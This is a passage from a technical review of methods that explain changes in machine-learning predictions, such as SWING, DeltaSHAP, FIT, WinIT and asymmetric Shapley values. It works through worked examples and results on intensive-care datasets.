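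This simple result usually doesn't hold for market prices. In standard financial models, prices fluctuate so much, even over very short periods, that the interaction between two factors doesn't vanish as the periods shrink. Which factor receives this interaction still depends on the order of updating. Junike and colleagues therefore average over all orders, which divides the interaction equally between the two factors. If no two factors jump at the same instant, averaging one order with its reverse gives the same result.

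When several factors jump together, the average has to cover every order in which they could change, and each factor gets its Shapley value for that jump. In a hospital system that keeps each blood result until a new one replaces it, every change is a jump. The natural way to apply the method to such data is to calculate Shapley values at each update and add them up.

Smoothness is necessary. Junike and colleagues give an example with F = |x − y|, where x and y always jump together by the same amount, so F stays at 0. The jumps have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Updating x before y credits x with 1 and y with −1 at the first jump, then 1/2 and −1/2 at the second. The running totals still grow in size without limit. Averaging the two orders gives both factors 0 in this example.

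They also apply the averaged method to one euro invested in the S&P 500, an index of US shares, from October 2021 to October 2022. The index fell by 17% while the dollar rose by 18% against the euro, so the investment's value in euros barely changed. The averaged method gives the index and the exchange rate contributions of similar size and opposite sign. Shapley values that use only the two endpoints are about −18.5 cents for the index and +16.5 cents for the exchange rate.

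### SWING

SWING, short for Shifted Window Integrated Gradients, applies the idea of a recorded path to models that read a window of recent measurements. Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Delta-XAI* after finding that ordinary integrated gradients explained changes well but started from an all-zero window and passed through inputs unlike any real patient's. SWING explains the change between predictions at times T₁ and T₂ in three steps.

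1. It takes past observations as references. The window that ended one time step before T₁ is one reference, and the window that ended one step before T₂ is the other.
2. It uses two paths for each reference, one to the window at T₁ and one to the window at T₂. It computes the contributions along both paths and subtracts the first set from the second. It then averages the results for the two references.
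3. It routes every path through the recorded windows. To get from the window at hour 9 to the window at hour 12, the path goes in a straight line to the window at hour 10, then to hour 11, then to hour 12.

In a small example with the share, the window holds one reading to keep the arithmetic short, although Kim and colleagues only consider time gaps shorter than the window. Let the recorded pairs of price and exchange rate be (0, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 3) at times 0 to 3, and let T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 3. The references are then times 0 and 2.

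| Reference | Path to time 3 | Path to time 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | (3, 6) | (1, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Time 2 | (0, 6) | (−2, 0) | (2, 6) |

Both references give (2, 6), the same as integrating along the history from time 1 to time 3. They agree because the part of the path before T₁ cancels in the subtraction, and subtracting a path that runs backwards from T₂ − 1 to T₁ is the same as adding the forward path. A feature's SWING contributions, summed over the whole window, therefore equal the integral along the recorded windows, apart from numerical error. These totals are additive over time, and a feature whose readings stayed constant throughout gets zero. The choice of references affects only how SWING divides a feature's total among individual readings.

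Kim and colleagues prove three properties. The contributions sum to the change in the prediction. Two models that compute the same function get the same contributions, even if they are implemented differently. Swapping T₁ and T₂ flips the sign of each contribution, because it reverses every subtraction in the definition.

### The Delta-XAI experiments

Kim and colleagues presented *Delta-XAI* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They compared SWING with 14 existing methods, which they had adapted to explain changes:

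- General methods that alter inputs and watch the output: LIME, FO and AFO.
- Gradient-based methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradSHAP.
- Methods designed for time series: FIT, WinIT, Dynamask, Extrmask, ContraLSP, TimeX, TimeX++ and TIMING.

The two main datasets came from intensive care. In MIMIC-III, the model predicted whether a patient would die within 24 hours, and in PhysioNet 2019, whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours. Both models read 48 hours of measurements. The other datasets were one of human movements, in which the model recognised activities such as walking or falling, and two synthetic ones. Most tests used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. On MIMIC-III, Kim and colleagues also tried a convolutional network and a transformer.

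Since nobody knows the correct explanation for the real data, the researchers scored each method by removing readings and measuring how much the predicted change moved. They removed a reading by replacing it with the previous one, which is called forward-filling. Replacing readings with zeros would have produced much less realistic inputs. On a measure of how unusual the altered data looked, zeros scored 0.840 and forward-filling 0.093.

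They used nine scores, which are variations on three ideas:

- Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the 50 highest-ranked readings one at a time and adds up the sizes of the resulting movements. Higher is better.
- Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) does the same with the 50 lowest-ranked readings. Lower is better.
- The correlation score compares the size of each contribution with the effect of removing that reading.

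Other versions of the first two also account for how well the 50 readings are ordered, or first average each reading's contributions over neighbouring prediction times. The table gives results for predictions one hour apart, with CPD and CPP multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | MIMIC-III CPD | MIMIC-III CPP | MIMIC-III correlation | PhysioNet CPD | PhysioNet CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
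| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 3.88 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| GradSHAP | 13.73 | 32.97 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 3.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| LIME | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.66 |

SWING came first on seven of the nine scores for MIMIC-III and six of the nine for PhysioNet. It also had the best CPD with the convolutional network (44.02, against 29.80 for TIMING) and with the transformer (25.50, against 22.53). On one synthetic dataset, where the correct label changes two steps after a spike, WinIT had a higher CPD than SWING (427, against 318).

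Removing the 50 lowest-ranked readings moved the prediction more than removing the 50 highest-ranked for all 14 existing methods on both hospital datasets. A likely reason, at least for integrated gradients, is that with an all-zero reference, a reading's contribution depends on its distance from zero, while the test replaces the reading with the previous one. SWING compares each reading with the one before it, much as the test does. Its lead is therefore good evidence that it finds readings whose latest change mattered, but weaker evidence that it explains changes in predictions better in general. The tests also ignored the signs of the contributions, so they don't show whether a method can distinguish readings that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

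SWING's lead was less consistent over longer gaps. For predictions 24 hours apart, its CPD of 41.07 was below that of integrated gradients (45.75) and TIMING (58.83), but its CPP of 60.29 was still much better than theirs (103.48 and 97.93). When Kim and colleagues removed the past references and the historical route at this gap, CPD rose slightly to 45.82, while CPP worsened to 104.05. These components therefore mainly help SWING identify the readings that don't matter.

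GradSHAP was the only SHAP method among the 14. It ranked sixth of the 15 methods by CPD on MIMIC-III and ninth on PhysioNet, and sixth by CPP on both. These rankings are weak evidence about the Shapley values in earlier sections, because GradSHAP doesn't switch inputs from old to new. It averages gradients at random points on lines from several references, so it is closely related to integrated gradients. The comparison did not include DeltaSHAP, the same group's Shapley method for patient monitors.

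SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for GradSHAP, which is fast enough for hourly predictions.

### When gradients fail

The methods in this section that use slopes don't work on decision trees, because a tree's prediction is constant except where it jumps. Suppose a tree predicts a 10% risk when lactate is below 2 and a 40% risk otherwise, and lactate rises from 1 to 3. The slope is 0 everywhere except at 2, where it doesn't exist, so integrated gradients attributes none of the 30-point increase in risk to lactate, while the Shapley value attributes all of it to lactate. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore treat integrated gradients as inapplicable to ensembles of trees, which are among the most common models for tabular data.

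The same problem can occur in a model that looks smooth. Mei and Lin point out that bank models often sort continuous quantities such as loan balances into buckets, which creates the same flat steps. Checking whether the contributions sum to Δ will usually reveal these steps, because the missing points leave a gap between the sum and Δ. Production systems may also not provide derivatives.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that neural networks with common components such as maximum functions may lack the continuous gradient that path methods need. If F is the larger of x and y and the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x and y are equal all along the path, and the slopes of F with respect to x and y don't exist at any point on it. Software that returns slopes anyway splits the change between x and y arbitrarily.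 An exact tie along a whole path is rare in real data, and a path that only crosses a point where the slopes don't exist causes no difficulty.

A categorical change has no intermediate values, whether a patient moves from a surgical ward to a medical one or a bank replaces one model with another. Mei and Lin advise keeping such changes as players that switch in one jump, possibly combined with gradients for the continuous inputs.

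One way to combine them is to compute integrated gradients for the continuous inputs twice, once with the old ward and once with the new, and average the results. The ward's contribution is the average of its effect before and after the other inputs have moved. The contributions still sum to Δ because they are averages over two complete routes, one on which the ward switches last and one on which it switches first.

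## Sliding windows and missing measurements: the DeltaSHAP method

The direct method is harder to apply to models whose input is a window of recent measurements, because the window moves forward with each prediction. A position such as "heart rate one hour ago" then holds a different reading, although only the newest row of measurements is new information.

Suppose a patient's heart rate over four hours is 80, 82, 110 and 112 beats per minute, and the model reads three hours at a time.

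| Position | Earlier window | Later window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours ago | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| One hour ago | 82 | 110 | +28 |
| Latest | 110 | 112 | +2 |

If every position is a player, the middle one seems to have changed most, but the 110 was already in the earlier window and the only new reading is the 112. The hybrid inputs are also odd. Switching only the middle position gives (80, 110, 110), which repeats a reading, and switching only the latest gives (80, 82, 112), which omits the 110. There would be too many players as well, because the MIMIC-III model in *Delta-XAI* takes 48 hours of 32 measurements as input, so up to 1,536 positions can change every hour.

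Missing measurements are another difficulty. A monitor may record heart rate every hour, while a laboratory measures lactate once or twice a day. The model needs a value for every variable at every time step, so hospitals often forward-fill the gaps with the last recorded value. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues describe an imaginary patient whose risk rises from 10% to 80% and then to 85%, although every value in the final hour is forward-filled. Standard explanations of the 85% can give these values a lot of credit, because models tend to rely on recent inputs. The doctor would learn more from the measurements behind the jump from 10% to 80%.

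### FIT and WinIT: size without direction

Two earlier methods assess how new measurements affect a running prediction. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which scores a new measurement by how well that measurement alone explains the latest shift in the prediction.

It first measures the distance between the new prediction and the previous one. Then it keeps only one of the new measurements and fills in the others with samples from a generative model that predicts them from the patient's history and the kept measurement. The average prediction over these samples is the partial prediction. The kept measurement's score is the first distance minus the distance between the new prediction and the partial one.

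The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new predicted probability p and another probability q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0 when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Four invented cases show how the score behaves.

| Previous prediction | Partial prediction | New prediction | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40% | +0.26 |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | +0.15 |
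| 10% | 5% | 40% | −0.24 |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | −0.32 |

The measurement raised the risk in the first case and lowered it in the second, but both scores are positive. A negative score means the measurement alone moves the prediction further from its final value. It does not mean the measurement lowered the risk, as the last case shows.

FIT also evaluates only the newest measurements, so it misses effects that take time to appear. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduced WinIT to capture these delayed effects. To find how much the heart rate at hour 3 matters for the prediction at hour 5, WinIT removes the heart rates from hours 3 to 5 and records how far the prediction moves. It then does the same for hours 4 and 5 only. If the prediction moves by 20 points the first time and 5 points the second, the reading at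 hour 3 gets a score of 15, the difference between the two. WinIT averages each reading's scores over the predictions that follow it.

Leung and colleagues tested FIT and WinIT on Delayed Spike, a synthetic dataset in which the label changes two steps after a spike. *Delta-XAI* later used the same dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIT scored 0.002 at identifying the spike and WinIT scored 0.996. Without the delay, FIT had scored 0.803.

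WinIT measures only the size of each movement, so it can't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Neither method's scores sum to Δ, and both need a separately trained generative model.

### How DeltaSHAP works

DeltaSHAP, which Kim and colleagues presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, gives signed contributions without a generative model. It has four steps.

1. The players are the features that have a measurement at the latest time step. All other features get zero.
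2. The method takes the later window, replaces every new measurement with the last earlier value of the same feature, and runs the model.
3. It puts the new measurements back one at a time in a random order, and credits each change in the prediction to the feature it has just put back.
4. It repeats this for 25 random orders and averages the results. It also rescales them to the right total, although each order already has that total.

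Every row except the newest stays the same, so no reading appears in the wrong hour. There are also far fewer players, because their number depends only on the newest row, not on the length of the window.

Kim and colleagues chose forward-filling because their model's preprocessing already uses it. When a lactate result is left out, the model therefore receives the same input as if the laboratory had not run the test. Many other methods fill the gap with zeros, which are less realistic. For a model that handles missing values differently, Kim and colleagues recommend using that model's own procedure.

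Forward-filling affects what a contribution means. If the previous lactate result is nine hours old, the new result's contribution covers nine hours of change, while the heart rate's contribution covers one. Labeling both as "changes in the last hour" would be misleading, so a display should show when each earlier value was recorded. A first measurement has no earlier value, so its contribution depends on the default supplied by the preprocessing.

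Some models also receive a flag for each value that shows whether it is a real measurement. The flag should switch together with the value, so a feature's contribution would include the effect of having been measured. A new result identical to the old one could therefore still get a nonzero contribution.

### The window-shift term

The contributions in DeltaSHAP sum to the following difference, called D here:

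D = F(later window) − F(later window with its newest row forward-filled)

Kim and colleagues call this difference Δ and describe it as the change between two consecutive predictions, but its second term is generally not the previous prediction. The previous prediction used a window that ended one step earlier. That window included an old row that has since dropped out, and the readings that remain were each one step closer to the end of the window than they are now.

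The actual change is therefore

Δ = D + s

where

s = F(later window with its newest row forward-filled) − F(earlier window)

The leftover term s, the window-shift term, is how much the prediction would have changed if nobody had measured anything new.

Take a model that reads two hours of data. Let h and l be the newest scores for heart rate and lactate, let p be the heart rate score one hour earlier, and let the risk in percentage points be

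F = 5 + 3h + hl + hp

At hours 1, 2 and 3 the heart rate score is 1, 2 and 4. Lactate is 1 at hour 2 and 3 at hour 3. The prediction at hour 2 uses h = 2, l = 1 and p = 1, so the risk is 5 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 15. The prediction at hour 3 uses h = 4, l = 3 and p = 2, so the risk is 5 + 12 + 12 + 8 = 37. The change is Δ = 37 − 15 = 22.

DeltaSHAP instead starts from the window for hour 3 with the newest row forward-filled, which has h = 2, l = 1 and p = 2. The risk for this window is 5 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 17, so D is 37 − 17 = 20 and s is 17 − 15 = 2. The 2 points in s come from the heart rate at hour 2, which now also counts as the previous hour's heart rate.

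If no measurements had arrived at hour 3, the risk would still have risen from 15 to 17, but DeltaSHAP would have had no players and so would have produced no attributions. The same is true of the imaginary patient whose risk rose from 80% to 85%. DeltaSHAP correctly gives no credit to the forward-filled values, but it leaves the 5-point rise unexplained.

The term is zero if the model uses only the newest row, or if the readings in the window have been constant. Otherwise there is no reason to expect it to be small. A simple remedy is to report s on its own line. Calculating it takes only one more run of the model, on the earlier window, and many systems will already have stored that prediction.

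A fairer remedy is to treat the window shift as an additional player. When it switches, the older rows change from those of the earlier window to those of the later one. The last row starts with the previous hour's values, and each feature's new measurement replaces its old one when that feature switches. The empty coalition then gives the earlier prediction and the full coalition the later one, so the contributions sum to Δ.

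A third option is to treat each feature's whole history as a single player and switch it from the earlier window to the later one. The methods compare as follows for the patient above.

| Method | Heart rate | Lactate | Window shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 14 | 6 | Not reported | 20 |
| DeltaSHAP with s on its own line | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| Window shift as a player | 13 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
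| Each feature's whole history as a player | 16 | 6 | No such player | 22 |

Reporting s on its own line is the same as always switching the window first. The term hp creates a 2-point interaction between the shift and the new heart rate, and this order gives all of it to the heart rate. Making the shift a player splits the interaction equally, but it also means that some hybrid inputs place the reading from hour 3 directly after the one from hour 1, omitting hour 2.

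Using whole histories also gives the right total and needs no extra player. But the 16 points for heart rate then combine the effect of the new reading with the effect of the older one moving back an hour. A feature with no new reading could get a nonzero contribution just because its older readings moved back, so whole histories are a poor choice for a doctor who wants to know what is new.

DeltaSHAP explains the change in a prediction over a single time step, but hospital alerts often cover several steps. The alerts that Hardt and colleagues studied compared a patient's risk 12 hours after admission with the risk every two hours afterwards, up to hour 24. They fired when the risk had grown by at least half and reached 20%. To explain such an alert, an analyst could run DeltaSHAP at each step and add up each feature's contributions. The total would match the rise in risk only if the analyst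 also included the window-shift terms from each step, which could become large over several hours.

### Tests on two hospital datasets

Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP on MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2019, the intensive care datasets they later used in *Delta-XAI*. MIMIC-III provided about 2.5 million prediction times from 41,000 stays, and PhysioNet provided about 1.1 million from 40,000. About 2.5% of the predictions in each dataset preceded the outcome the model was meant to predict. The model was an LSTM in both cases.

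The eight methods compared with DeltaSHAP were LIME, GradSHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, FO, AFO, FIT and WinIT. FO replaces a feature with zero or random noise and measures how much the prediction changes. AFO, which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced, uses values drawn from the training data instead.

The main score builds on the cumulative prediction difference, which Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) introduced in *TIMING*. Older tests removed all the highest-ranked readings at once. If two readings contribute +5 and −5, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, and the explanation looks wrong. The cumulative prediction difference is calculated by removing readings one at a time and adding up the absolute changes, which gives 10 in this example.

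Jang and colleagues showed that this makes a difference in practice. They ranked readings by integrated gradients, once by signed contribution and once by absolute size. On a test that removed 10% of the readings at once, the signed ranking changed more of the model's decisions. On the cumulative test, the absolute ranking did better. It scored 0.342, against 0.248 for the signed ranking.

For DeltaSHAP, the test removes up to a quarter of the features measured at the latest step, starting with those that have the largest contributions. It records the prediction's cumulative movement after each removal and averages these totals. A second score is calculated the same way but starts with the smallest contributions, so less movement is better. Other scores measure how much the removals change the model's AUC or the area under its precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to performance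 on rare outcomes. The table gives the results for MIMIC-III, with all scores except the time multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Movement, largest removed | Movement, smallest removed | AUC change, largest removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 3.04 | 395.08 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 14.35 | 402.70 | 0.03 |
| FO | 13.55 | 14.14 | 326.52 | 1.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 14.51 | 404.24 | 0.04 |
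| AFO | 13.08 | 15.14 | 311.16 | 39.62 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 16.16 | 407.65 | 0.12 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 16.56 | 202.09 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 8.20 | 21.58 | 274.03 | 0.22 |
| GradSHAP | 6.20 | 19.68 | 120.45 | 0.03 |

DeltaSHAP's main score of 22.59 is 62% higher than that of DeepLIFT, the best rival. However, this score corresponds to an average movement of only 0.23 percentage points, so most predictions in the test probably changed very little. The results do not show separately how well the method explains the sharp rises that would set off an alert.

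DeltaSHAP leads on ten of the twelve scores, although Kim and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms every rival. On MIMIC-III, FIT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all have a larger AUC change. On PhysioNet, AFO and FIT score 24.17 and 24.16 for the change in the precision–recall measure, against 22.49 for DeltaSHAP. DeltaSHAP's lead in the main score is much smaller on PhysioNet, where it scores 3.68 against 3.27 for AFO, although AFO took about 14 seconds per explanation.

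The claim that DeltaSHAP takes 33% less time than the fastest rival is weak because it is based on times of 0.02 and 0.03 seconds, both rounded to the nearest hundredth. In another experiment in the paper, DeltaSHAP took 0.05 seconds with the same settings, which would make it slower than three of the rivals. All of these times are short enough for hourly monitoring.

### One random order is almost enough

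Kim and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which they changed one part of the method at a time to see how much each part mattered. These are the main scores on MIMIC-III.

| Version of DeltaSHAP | Main score |
|---|---|
| 1 random order | 22.14 |
| 10 random orders | 22.56 |
| 25 random orders (default) | 22.58 |
| 100 random orders | 22.61 |
| 25 random orders, zeros instead of forward-filling | 8.49 |

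With a single random order, and so without averaging, DeltaSHAP reaches 98% of its default score. Replacing forward-filling with zeros cuts the default score by more than 60%. With zeros, DeltaSHAP would have ranked seventh of the nine methods, ahead of only LIME and GradSHAP. Its advantage therefore comes almost entirely from comparing each new measurement with the previous one.

Much of this is because the test removes a measurement by forward-filling, which is also how DeltaSHAP represents an absent measurement. Suppose three new measurements contribute +5, −3 and +1 and don't interact. Removing any of them moves the prediction by the size of its contribution, whatever the test has already removed. If the test removes them in order of size, the sizes of the movements add up to 5, then 8, then 9, and no other ranking gives a larger total at any step. Without interactions, DeltaSHAP therefore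 always gets the highest possible score, and it needs only one order to do so.

The small gain from using 100 orders instead of 1 suggests that measurements from the same hour rarely interact strongly enough in this LSTM to change their ranking. Shapley averaging could matter more in a model with stronger interactions, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Another useful baseline would have been to forward-fill each new measurement on its own and rank the measurements by how much the prediction changes. This needs only one extra model run per measurement. If it also scored about 22, the reason to use Shapley values would be their other properties, such as contributions that sum to D.

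Unmeasured features also put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Forward-filling such a feature changes nothing, so a method that ranks it highly wastes a removal. For the second score, the test removes as many features as have no new measurement, plus a quarter of those that do. With 6 of 40 features measured, that is 34 + 2 = 36 removals. DeltaSHAP gives the 34 unmeasured features zero, so the test can remove them first without changing the prediction. If a competing method gives them credit, the test removes more of the real measurements. This penalty is fair when the aim is to explain a change, but most of the competing methods were designed to explain a single prediction.

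Other experiments confirm that such scores depend heavily on how the test removes readings. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues scored the same set of explanations at 28.12 when they replaced readings with zeros, 14.85 with averages and 12.98 with forward-filling. Leung and colleagues found that whether gradient-based methods or methods that remove features ranked higher depended on how long the test kept masking a feature after each reading.

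FIT and WinIT also ranked differently in the two evaluations. In DeltaSHAP's evaluation, FIT beat WinIT on the main score, 12.60 to 10.06. *Delta-XAI* used the same dataset and type of model but removed 50 readings from anywhere in the window, and WinIT beat FIT on the cumulative prediction difference, 19.64 to 3.40. Testing only the newest row favors FIT, which scores only new measurements, while WinIT was designed to find delayed effects.

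Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns more generally that explanations can score well on automatic measures without being correct or useful. Like the tests in *Delta-XAI*, the DeltaSHAP tests ignore signs, although signs distinguish the method from FIT and WinIT.

### A recovering patient and a delayed effect

A case from Kim and colleagues shows why the sign of a contribution matters. A patient's oxygen saturation rose from 60% to 98%, while the blood glucose reading was above 300 mg/dL (normal is below 120). DeltaSHAP gave oxygen a large negative contribution and glucose a positive one, so a doctor could see that the patient's breathing had improved and that glucose was now raising the risk. A method that gave only the size of each contribution would have listed both as important without showing which raised the risk and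 which lowered it.

Kim and colleagues support this interpretation with medical studies that link low oxygen and high glucose to heart failure. This is a useful plausibility check, but they chose the cases themselves and report no clinician ratings. A saturation of 60% can also be a measurement error, for example from a sensor that slipped off a finger, and its contribution would be the same either way.

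The DeltaSHAP paper acknowledges that the method may miss delayed effects because it considers only the latest measurements. The Delayed Spike dataset is an extreme example. Suppose a model has learned the dataset's rule perfectly, so that its prediction jumps from 0 to 1 two steps after the spike. At the jump, the newest measurements don't affect the prediction, so it stays at 1 when they are replaced with forward-filled values. D is therefore 0, which leaves no change for DeltaSHAP to attribute to the measurements.

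The window-shift term equals 1, which is the whole jump. A user who saw that term would at least know to look further back, but could not identify the spike from it, because the shift moves all the older readings at once. To find the spike, the user needs a method that gives contributions to individual readings throughout the window, such as WinIT or SWING.

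## Impossible mixtures of old and new values, and inputs that affect one another

Suppose a patient's blood pressure rises from 95/60 to 150/100 within an hour. The first number is the peak pressure in each heartbeat (systolic) and the second is the low point between beats (diastolic). If the diastolic pressure switches first, the input combines the old systolic value with the new diastolic one, giving 95/100, where the low point is above the peak. No patient can have this reading, but the Shapley calculation runs the model on it and uses the result.

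The same thing happens when one input is a function of another. If someone 1.80 m tall goes from 80 kg to 90 kg, their body-mass index (BMI) rises from 24.7 to 27.8. Switching only the weight gives 90 kg with a BMI of 24.7, which would require a height of 1.91 m. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data of a hybrid person who has never married but is somebody's husband.

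The patient model from earlier sections shows how such hybrids affect the contributions. The heart rate score rose from 1 to 3 and the lactate score from 1 to 2, and the risk rose from 19 to 31. Suppose that high lactate can raise the heart rate. Suppose also that everyone with a lactate score of 1 has a heart rate score of 1, while half of the patients with a lactate score of 2 have a heart rate score of 3 and the other half have 1. Then no real patient has the new heart rate score of 3 with the old lactate score of 1.

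Let R be the model's prediction for that hybrid. The Shapley values are

heart rate = (R − 11) / 2

lactate = (35 − R) / 2

The two contributions sum to 12 whatever R is, as in the earlier example of a software fault. The original model's R is 25, which gives the usual contributions of 7 and 5. A second model could agree with the first on every real patient but give R = 35. Its contributions would be 12 and 0, and no test of accuracy on real patients could distinguish the two models.

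In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often unrealistic inputs spoil an explanation. They trained a detector to find outliers among simulated cases with 20 inputs. In each outlier, the first five inputs disagreed with the other fifteen, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. When they filled in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Filling them in this way had created combinations that the detector flagged as outliers.

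A detector that compares two successive inputs can have this problem even if both are normal. If it scores both at 0, but scores one hybrid at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the contributions are +0.4 and −0.4 even though the score did not change. The problem is probably milder for readings taken an hour apart than for unrelated inputs, because a hybrid of two similar inputs is usually close to both.

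### Switching linked inputs together

The simplest remedy is to treat linked inputs as a single player. If systolic and diastolic pressure always switch together, the model never receives the old value of one with the new value of the other. The pair then gets only one contribution, but most readers think of blood pressure as one measurement. Owen values, covered in the next section, can divide a group's contribution among its members, but computing them requires running the model on the mixtures that grouping avoids.

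Grouping is less useful when many inputs are linked. Heart rate, lactate, temperature and blood pressure all affect one another, and grouping all four might leave a single contribution equal to Δ. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead calculate a contribution for each input and add these up within clusters of dependent inputs. Adding them up makes a long list easier to read but doesn't make the hybrids more realistic, so they use a different method for that.

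If a known formula determines one input from others, the analyst can recompute that input for each mixture of old and new values. For example, weight and height can be the players, with BMI calculated from them in each mixture. This adds almost no computation, but few medical measurements are related by exact formulas.

### Filling in the unswitched inputs from data

Aas and colleagues use conditional filling, the version of SHAP described earlier that averages the prediction over cases matching the inputs already switched. A hybrid with a new weight of 90 kg would therefore be filled in with the BMIs of people who weigh 90 kg.

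However, this changes what the contributions add up to. When no inputs have been switched, there are no values to match, so the starting point is the average prediction for the whole dataset instead of the earlier prediction. Suppose half the patients in the example have a lactate score of 1, half have a score of 2, and all have the same glucose.

| Known new values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
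| None | 23 |
| Lactate | 27 |
| Heart rate | 31 |
| Both | 31 |

Lactate gets the average of 4 and 0, which is 2, and heart rate gets the average of 8 and 4, which is 6. These sum to 8, the gap between the later prediction and the average patient's, although the risk rose by 12. Explaining the earlier prediction in the same way and subtracting its values gives 4.7 for lactate and 7.3 for heart rate. These sum to 12, but unchanged inputs can now get credit, as they can whenever one explanation is subtracted from another.

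Conditional filling can also credit an input that the model never uses, as in the y² example. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model in which BMI got high importance this way because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches may include only the person whose prediction is being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a person's values is unique in the data, as in the y² example, every input gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Analysts can instead match on similar values, assume a Gaussian distribution, or train another model to fill in the values. But the true conditional averages are unknown for real data, so the results are hard to check.

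*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) tested conditional filling on models that predict survival from a patient's past visits. Each player was one feature in one period. The conditional version predicted each absent value from the previous period's data, using a linear formula plus random noise. The marginal version took absent values from other patients, regardless of what was already known about the patient in question.

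Anokhina and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients and measured each method's error against correct answers, which they calculated by conditional filling with the exact distributions that generated the data. With a model called DySurv, the error was 0.0032 for conditional filling and 0.0064 for marginal filling. With another, Dynamic-DeepHit, it was 0.0273 for conditional filling, 0.0135 for marginal filling and 0.0265 for random noise. Conditional filling did poorly with Dynamic-DeepHit even though the test was designed in favour of conditional filling. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear links between visits. It may also be more sensitive to small errors in the filled-in values.

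They also removed the highest-ranked measurements from the records of real patients with liver disease and recorded how far the predictions moved. With DySurv, the predictions moved slightly further when marginal filling had produced the ranking (0.0262 against 0.0247). With Dynamic-DeepHit, the two methods tied. This test favours marginal filling because it replaces the removed values with other patients' data. All of these experiments explained single predictions relative to an average, so they are only indirect evidence about changes between predictions.

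### Restricting the orders to respect cause and time

Frye, Rowat and Feige change the orders as well as the filling. Their asymmetric Shapley values are a weighted average over walks, with weights that the analyst chooses:

φᵢ = Σ w(order) × (effect of switching i in that order)

Each order in which the inputs switch from old to new values has a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. To respect causes, the analyst gives equal weight to every order in which known causes switch before their effects, and zero weight to the rest. The resulting contributions still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry. Two inputs that carry exactly the same information can get different contributions if one causes the other.

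The analyst doesn't need to know every causal link. For a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, Frye and colleagues required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight inputs. They measured each input's share of the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small share under ordinary Shapley values but the largest under asymmetric ones, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

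In the patient example, lactate causes the heart rate to rise, so lactate should switch to its new value first. This removes the impossible hybrid, but if heart rate keeps its old value during that step, lactate gets 4 and heart rate gets 8. Lactate now gets less than the 5 it got from averaging both orders, because the whole interaction goes to heart rate. It also gets no credit for the rise in heart rate it caused.

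For this reason, Frye and colleagues combine the restricted orders with conditional filling. When lactate switches to 2, the heart rate becomes 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the average prediction is 27. Lactate gets 27 − 19 = 8. Of this, 4 is its direct effect and 4 comes from the rise in heart rate that lactate would normally cause. Heart rate gets the remaining 4, because it rose by more than the average for this lactate score.

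| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old values, both orders | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| One player for both inputs | 12 jointly | 12 jointly | 12 |
| Conditional filling, both orders | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Conditional filling, later minus earlier | 4.7 | 7.3 | 12 |
| Old values, lactate first | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Conditional filling, lactate first, later minus earlier | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A mistake about the direction of cause can distort the attributions. If the analyst wrongly believed that heart rate drives lactate, the method in the last row would assign 10.7 to heart rate and 1.3 to lactate. Frye and colleagues warn that a domain expert should verify any causal information before an analyst uses it.

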